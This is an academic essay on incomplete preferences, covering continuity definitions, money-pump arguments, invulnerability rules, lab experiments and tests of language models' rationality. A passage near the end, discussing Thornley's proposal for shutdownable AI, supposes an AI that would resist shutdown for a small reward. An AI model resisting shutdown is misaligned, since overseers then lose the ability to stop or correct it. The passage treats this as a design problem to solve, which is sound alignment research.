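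Karni's definition also makes weak preference depend on which other options exist. On a menu of just A, B and A-plus = (2.5, 1.5), the only strict preference is for A-plus over A. Nothing beats B or A-plus, so the agent is indifferent between them and ranks B above A, even though A and B are non-comparable in the full plane. If we add T = (3, 3), which beats all three, the agent is still indifferent between B and A-plus, because T is the only option that beats either of them. They would be non-comparable if the menu also included options only slightly better than each of them.

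Galaabaatar and Karni's assumption provides this supply for lotteries. The best lottery beats every other one, so it is the only lottery that nothing beats, and it really is at least as good as all the rest. Any other lottery has slightly better ones nearby, obtained by mixing in a small chance of the best. The argument doesn't use the worst lottery. However, the assumption requires every function in U to rank the same lottery first. The drinker who is torn between tea and cocoa satisfies it only if we add a prize that every function ranks above both. Such a prize is often easy to imagine, but it is odd that the agent's attitude to tea and cocoa should depend on whether the theorist has included it.

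Karni and Vierø work with lotteries over sums of money, with no largest sum, and assume that the agent prefers more money to less. So for every lottery there is a better one. The problem of unbeaten lotteries therefore does not arise, and they do not need a best lottery.

Evren instead changed the definition, so that it compares p and q after mixing the same third lottery w into both:

p ≿' q exactly when, for all lotteries r and w and every α from 0 to 1, r ≻ αp + (1 − α)w implies r ≻ αq + (1 − α)w.

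With α = 1 this is the original condition, so the new definition is at least as strict. Mixing moves options away from the edge, so other options can beat them. In the example with scores up to 1, suppose that mixing options averages their scores. An equal mixture of (1, 0.2) with (0, 0) gives (0.5, 0.1), and an equal mixture of (0.9, 0.9) with (0, 0) gives (0.45, 0.45). The option (0.6, 0.3) beats the first mixture but not the second, so (1, 0.2) is no longer weakly preferred to (0.9, 0.9). The option (0.46, 0.46) beats the second mixture but not the first, so (0.9, 0.9) is not weakly preferred to (1, 0.2) either, and the two options are non-comparable, as they should be.

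Using this definition, Evren proved the representation for finitely or infinitely many prizes, without assuming a best or worst lottery. But the definition applies only to options that the agent can mix, whereas Karni's requires only a strict preference. The mixture-based definition also relies on independence for its meaning, because if mixing in a common lottery could change how the agent compares p with q, we could infer little about that comparison from the mixtures.

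## Must a coherent agent have complete preferences?

Under Karni's definition, preferences can be incomplete and still continuous in both ways, but they might be incoherent for some other reason. A common argument in AI safety holds that sufficiently advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility, because agents that don't will make choices that leave them worse off by their own standards. Maximizing a single utility function requires complete preferences, so the argument implies that advanced systems will have them. Karni answers only the separate argument that continuity implies completeness. The writers on AI discussed below do not draw on Karni's note, so its relevance to their debate is an inference.

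Continuity comes up in that debate as one of the axioms behind expected utility. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who rejects the argument about AI, states it as the condition that if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some mixture of X and Z is strictly better than Y and some other mixture is strictly worse. This is a version of the Archimedean condition, which does not force completeness by itself. Suppose the earlier agent, who prefers one option to another when it is higher on both scores, treats mixing options as averaging their scores. This agent satisfies Thornley's condition, transitivity and independence, but still cannot compare A = (2, 1) with B = (1, 2). Karni's definition of weak preference matters only to someone who also wants that relation to be closed.

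### Which relation guides choice?

Karni's agent has two relations that could count as its strict preference, ≻ and the asymmetric part of ≿'. Evren asked which one the agent acts on. Suppose it chooses between A = (2, 1) and C = (1.5, 1). A is higher on the first score and ties on the second, so A ≿' C holds and C ≿' A does not, but A ≻ C fails. An agent guided by ≿' takes A, but one guided by ≻ may take C, because it rejects an option only when another is ranked above it by ≻.

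The agent guided by ≿' looks more sensible, but the strict preference that its choices reveal is the asymmetric part of ≿', whose contour sets are not open. If A's second score falls from 1 to 0.99, the agent may choose either option. It behaves as Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok described, with closed weak preferences and strict preferences that small changes can undo. The agent guided by ≻ behaves exactly like the agent in Evren's theory, as Evren points out. Karni's pair of relations is therefore less of a reconciliation than it first seems, because it keeps both kinds of continuity only if we count a relation that the agent does not act on. That relation may still describe the agent's judgements, and with enough options available one could work out ≿' from the choices of an agent guided by ≻.

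Evren accepts that an agent guided by ≻ may take C, which does as well as A on the second score, in exchange for being able to find the agent's choices by maximizing one function in U at a time. Evren thinks of each function as a possible self of the agent, any of which might make the choice. On Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's account, the agent is more like a coalition that must take an improvement for one member if it makes no other member worse off. The trade-off seems reasonable to Evren, especially if one treats the representation as an analytical tool and not as a normative statement.

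That defence is fair for an economist who wants to predict choices, but it helps less if we want to know whether the agent chooses well by its own standards. The loss can also be large, since an agent guided by ≻ may also give up A for (−100, 1) if the two tie exactly on the second score.

### The money pump

Suppose the agent holds A, and someone offers to swap it for B, and then to swap B for A-minus = (1.5, 0.5). The agent has no strict preference between A and B, or between B and A-minus, so it may accept both swaps. It then holds an option lower than A on both scores, although it could have kept A. This cannot happen to an agent with complete and transitive preferences. If A and B were equally good, B would be better than A-minus, and the agent would refuse the second swap.

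Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses arguments of this kind to defend completeness as a requirement of rationality, but concedes that the simple pump does not force the agent to lose anything. The agent may stop at B, in which case the exploiter has only traded one option for another. An agent that foresees both offers can also refuse the first, since accepting it could lead to something worse than A but nothing better.

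Gustafsson then turns this caution against the agent. Let A-double-minus be (1.25, 0.25) and B-minus be (0.5, 1.5). The agent holds A and knows that it will get the following offers in order, until it accepts one:

1. A-minus in exchange for A
2. A-double-minus in exchange for A
3. B in exchange for A
4. B-minus in exchange for A

We can work backwards from the last offer, where the agent might accept B-minus because it cannot compare it with A. Refusing the third offer could therefore lead to B-minus, which is worse than B, but not to anything better than B. So a cautious agent accepts the third offer and gets B. At the second offer, the agent in effect chooses between A-double-minus and B, which it cannot compare, so it might take A-double-minus. Refusing the first offer could then lead to something worse than A-minus but not to anything better. So the agent accepts A-minus, although it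 could have kept A by refusing all four offers.

The argument needs several assumptions. The most disputed is Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach, not on those it has already turned down. Gustafsson compares a rejected option to a sunk cost.

Thornley rejects this assumption for advanced AI systems. Such a system could, as a rule, refuse any option that is strictly worse than one it has already turned down. In the simple pump, an agent that has swapped A for B would refuse A-minus. Refusing does not go against its preferences, because it has no preference between B and A-minus.

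The same rule stops the longer pump. An agent that has refused B will not take B-minus at the fourth offer, so refusing the third offer is no longer risky. An agent that has refused A-minus will not take A-double-minus. Refusing the first offer can now lead only to A or B, so the agent has no reason to accept A-minus.

Gustafsson acknowledges that a binding tie-breaking rule would block the argument, and defends Separability against it. But Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while Thornley asks what advanced AI systems will be like. For Thornley's question, it seems enough that an agent can follow the rule and avoid the loss, even if some philosophers would call its memory of rejected options irrational.

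### Would the gaps survive?

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, developed a more general rule for agents with incomplete preferences. The agent compares whole plans and never follows one that is strictly worse than another plan that was available. Petersen proved that such an agent avoids both forced losses and merely permitted ones, including when it is uncertain about outcomes. The proofs do not require transitivity, only the weaker assumption that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one.

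Petersen was answering John Wentworth and David Lorell, who had argued that gaps in preferences make agents play strictly dominated strategies. One can think of an agent with gaps as a committee that makes a change only if every member agrees. Such a committee can gain by agreeing on a compromise in advance. Suppose its two members have scores of (5, 5), and a coin toss will decide which swap it can make, (8, 4) on heads or (4, 8) on tails. Each swap lowers one member's score, so a committee that decides case by case refuses both. If it commits in advance to accepting either swap, the expected scores are (6, 6), which is better for both members. The committee therefore does better by acting as if it had settled how to trade one score against the other.

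An agent that compares whole plans will not refuse both swaps, but its preferences may still be incomplete. Accepting only on heads gives expected scores of (6.5, 4.5), and accepting only on tails gives (4.5, 6.5). Neither is strictly worse than the (6, 6) from accepting both, so the agent may follow any of the three plans. Evren's result on convex sets explains why the agent can still look as if it had complete preferences. If it can randomize between plans, every plan it may choose maximizes some weighted average of the scores. For instance, accepting only on heads is best when the first score has at least three quarters of the weight. Each plan therefore fits some complete preference, but the agent's own preferences do not determine which one.

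Petersen draws the same distinction between what an agent may do and what it does. If a mule that cannot compare hay with water sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it has not acquired a preference for hay. Petersen also considers agents that do not know which choices lie ahead. If no new options appear, following the rule does not fill any gaps in their preferences. If new options do appear, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how far the gaps can close. Wentworth and Lorell's argument therefore counts against agents that refuse every change they do not strictly prefer, but it does not show that a capable agent must end up with complete preferences.

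In the coin-toss example, the agent strictly prefers the gamble between (8, 4) and (4, 8) to (5, 5), although it prefers neither outcome to (5, 5). *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proposes an axiom that forbids this. Under the axiom, one lottery can be strictly better than another only if some outcome of the first is strictly better than some outcome of the second. When preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of outcomes, this axiom conflicts with independence. The paper gives up independence and continues to allow incomplete preferences, whereas Evren keeps independence and allows preferences like this agent's. Giving up independence would also remove the reason for thinking that the agent must prefer the gamble, which this case for a compromise depends on. But it would make Galaabaatar and Karni's representation unavailable, since that relies on independence.

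Thornley's proposal for AI systems that let people shut them down is perhaps the best candidate for a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences that does not seem foolish. An agent that is indifferent between being shut down and continuing would resist shutdown for a small reward. If it has a preference gap between the two instead, a small reward need not make it resist, just as an extra month did not settle the patient's choice between two treatments. This gives designers a reason to want gaps, though it does not show that training will produce them.

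### The money pump with Karni's strict preference

Thornley's rule forbids choosing an option that is "strictly worse" than one the agent has rejected, so its effect depends on how we define strict preference. Suppose the exploiter offers B for A and then C = (1.5, 1) for B. The agent cannot compare B with C, so it may accept both swaps. Under Karni's ≻, A is not strictly preferred to C because they tie on the second score, so the rule does not stop the second swap. The agent can therefore end up with C, even though A is better on one score and worse on neither.

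Gustafsson would call C a souring of A, meaning that C is certainly worse in something the agent cares about and otherwise the same. Gustafsson also defines strict preference as the asymmetric part of weak preference, so an agent with weak preference ≿' strictly prefers A to C, and Thornley's rule forbids C. An agent that applies the rule this way avoids the loss, but it is then guided by ≿', and its revealed strict preference is no longer open. Karni's definition therefore does not protect against money pumps, and an agent that acts on ≻ is exposed to losses that an exploiter can arrange by lowering one score at a time.

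### Can choices tell indifference from non-comparability?

If no behaviour could distinguish a gap in an agent's preferences from indifference, it would hardly matter whether a coherent agent had gaps. According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage discussed the difficulty of telling the two apart and chose to work with the relation "is not preferred to". This is the negation definition of weak preference, so his choice set the problem aside without solving it.

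Gustafsson notes that relabelling all of an expected-utility maximizer's indifferences as gaps would not make the agent easier to exploit. The distinction between indifference and a gap matters in practice only if gaps persist after small changes like the patient's extra month, and Gustafsson stipulates that they do. To tell the two apart, an observer therefore needs to see choices involving slightly better or worse options.

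A forum exchange from August 2026 shows how easily people can miss this point. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (Grilo, 2026) summarizes theorems that the economist Peter Hammond published in 1988. Hammond considered rules that select at least one acceptable option at every choice point of every finite decision tree. The rule must depend only on the consequences the agent can reach, and the options it accepts at a choice point must not depend on how the agent got there. Behaviour that satisfies these premises maximizes a preference ranking, and adding continuity gives expected utility. A commenter objected that this shows only that one can represent the agent's behaviour as complete, not that the agent should have complete preferences when comparing its options.

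The objection is right about a single pair. If the rule accepts both A and B, Hammond's ranking treats them as equally good, whatever the agent thinks. But the premises also exclude behaviour that would reveal a gap in the agent's preferences. Suppose an agent can take A-plus = (2.5, 1.5) or move on to a choice between A and B. If only consequences matter, A-plus and B are acceptable and A is not, because A-plus beats it. The agent can reach B only by moving on, so moving on must be acceptable. If its history does not count, it must then accept both A and B. This makes A acceptable, which is a contradiction. An agent with gaps can avoid the contradiction by remembering that it turned down A-plus, as Thornley's rule requires. Hammond's premise about history therefore plays much the same role in his argument as Separability does in Gustafsson's.

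Georgios Gerasimou designed an experiment to distinguish indifference from non-comparability in people's choices. *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021) reports that 282 subjects saw 50 menus, each offering two to four of the same six pairs of gift cards. Each pair was worth £20. Subjects could choose several pairs from a menu, and half of the subjects could also postpone the choice at a small cost. At the end, the experimenter drew one menu at random and subjects made a final choice from it, receiving less cash if they picked something they had not chosen the first time. Subjects who had chosen everything on that menu got a random item from it, which discouraged choosing everything unless they liked all the items equally.

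Gerasimou compared three models of how people choose. In ordinary utility maximization, people choose everything that is best. The other two models assume incomplete preferences and separate gaps from indifference in different ways:

- **Undominated choice:** people choose every option that no other option beats. They choose both A and B whether they are indifferent or cannot compare them, but only someone with a gap may also choose both B and A-plus while choosing A-plus alone over A.
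- **Dominant choice:** people choose only if some option is at least as good as all the others, and otherwise postpone. They choose both options if indifferent and neither if they cannot compare them.

*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2026) gives the latest figures. For around 55 percent of subjects, one of the three models explains their choices well. Utility maximization fits best for 33 percent of all subjects, and one of the models with incomplete preferences fits best for 22 percent. An earlier analysis found that nearly two thirds of the subjects best fitted by models with incomplete preferences showed both indifference and indecision, as distinct patterns.

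The option to postpone also seems to have made choices more consistent. Leaving aside the menus where subjects postponed, about 13 percent of those who had the option made choices that fitted utility maximization perfectly, compared with about 4 percent of those who had to choose. Among subjects with the option, 14 of the 69 who postponed at least once were perfectly consistent, compared with 3 of the 66 who never did. We would expect this if some people postpone when they cannot compare the options and choose consistently when they can.

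However, the percentages depend heavily on the method of analysis. *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou 2021) classified 72 percent of the subjects who had to choose as approximate utility maximizers. That analysis considered no models with incomplete preferences and allowed up to 15 of the 50 choices to deviate from utility maximization. With only six gift-card pairs, the experiment could also offer few of the slight improvements that reveal a gap, so some gaps may have been mistaken for indifference. The experiment shows that choices can distinguish gaps from indifference, but it is weak evidence of how common gaps are.

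Tests on language models are less informative. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several models for completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and found that models that reason before answering satisfy these axioms more often. They count a model as violating completeness if it calls two options incomparable or changes its choice when the options are reordered. But an indifferent model that always picks the first option would also change its choice. And a model that always gives the same answer may have imposed a ranking where it had none. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found something similar when models reasoned about preferences given to them as input. In one set of tests, when the stated preferences left a pair unranked, all four models almost always used a lexicographic order, which ranks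 options by one attribute and uses the next only to break ties.
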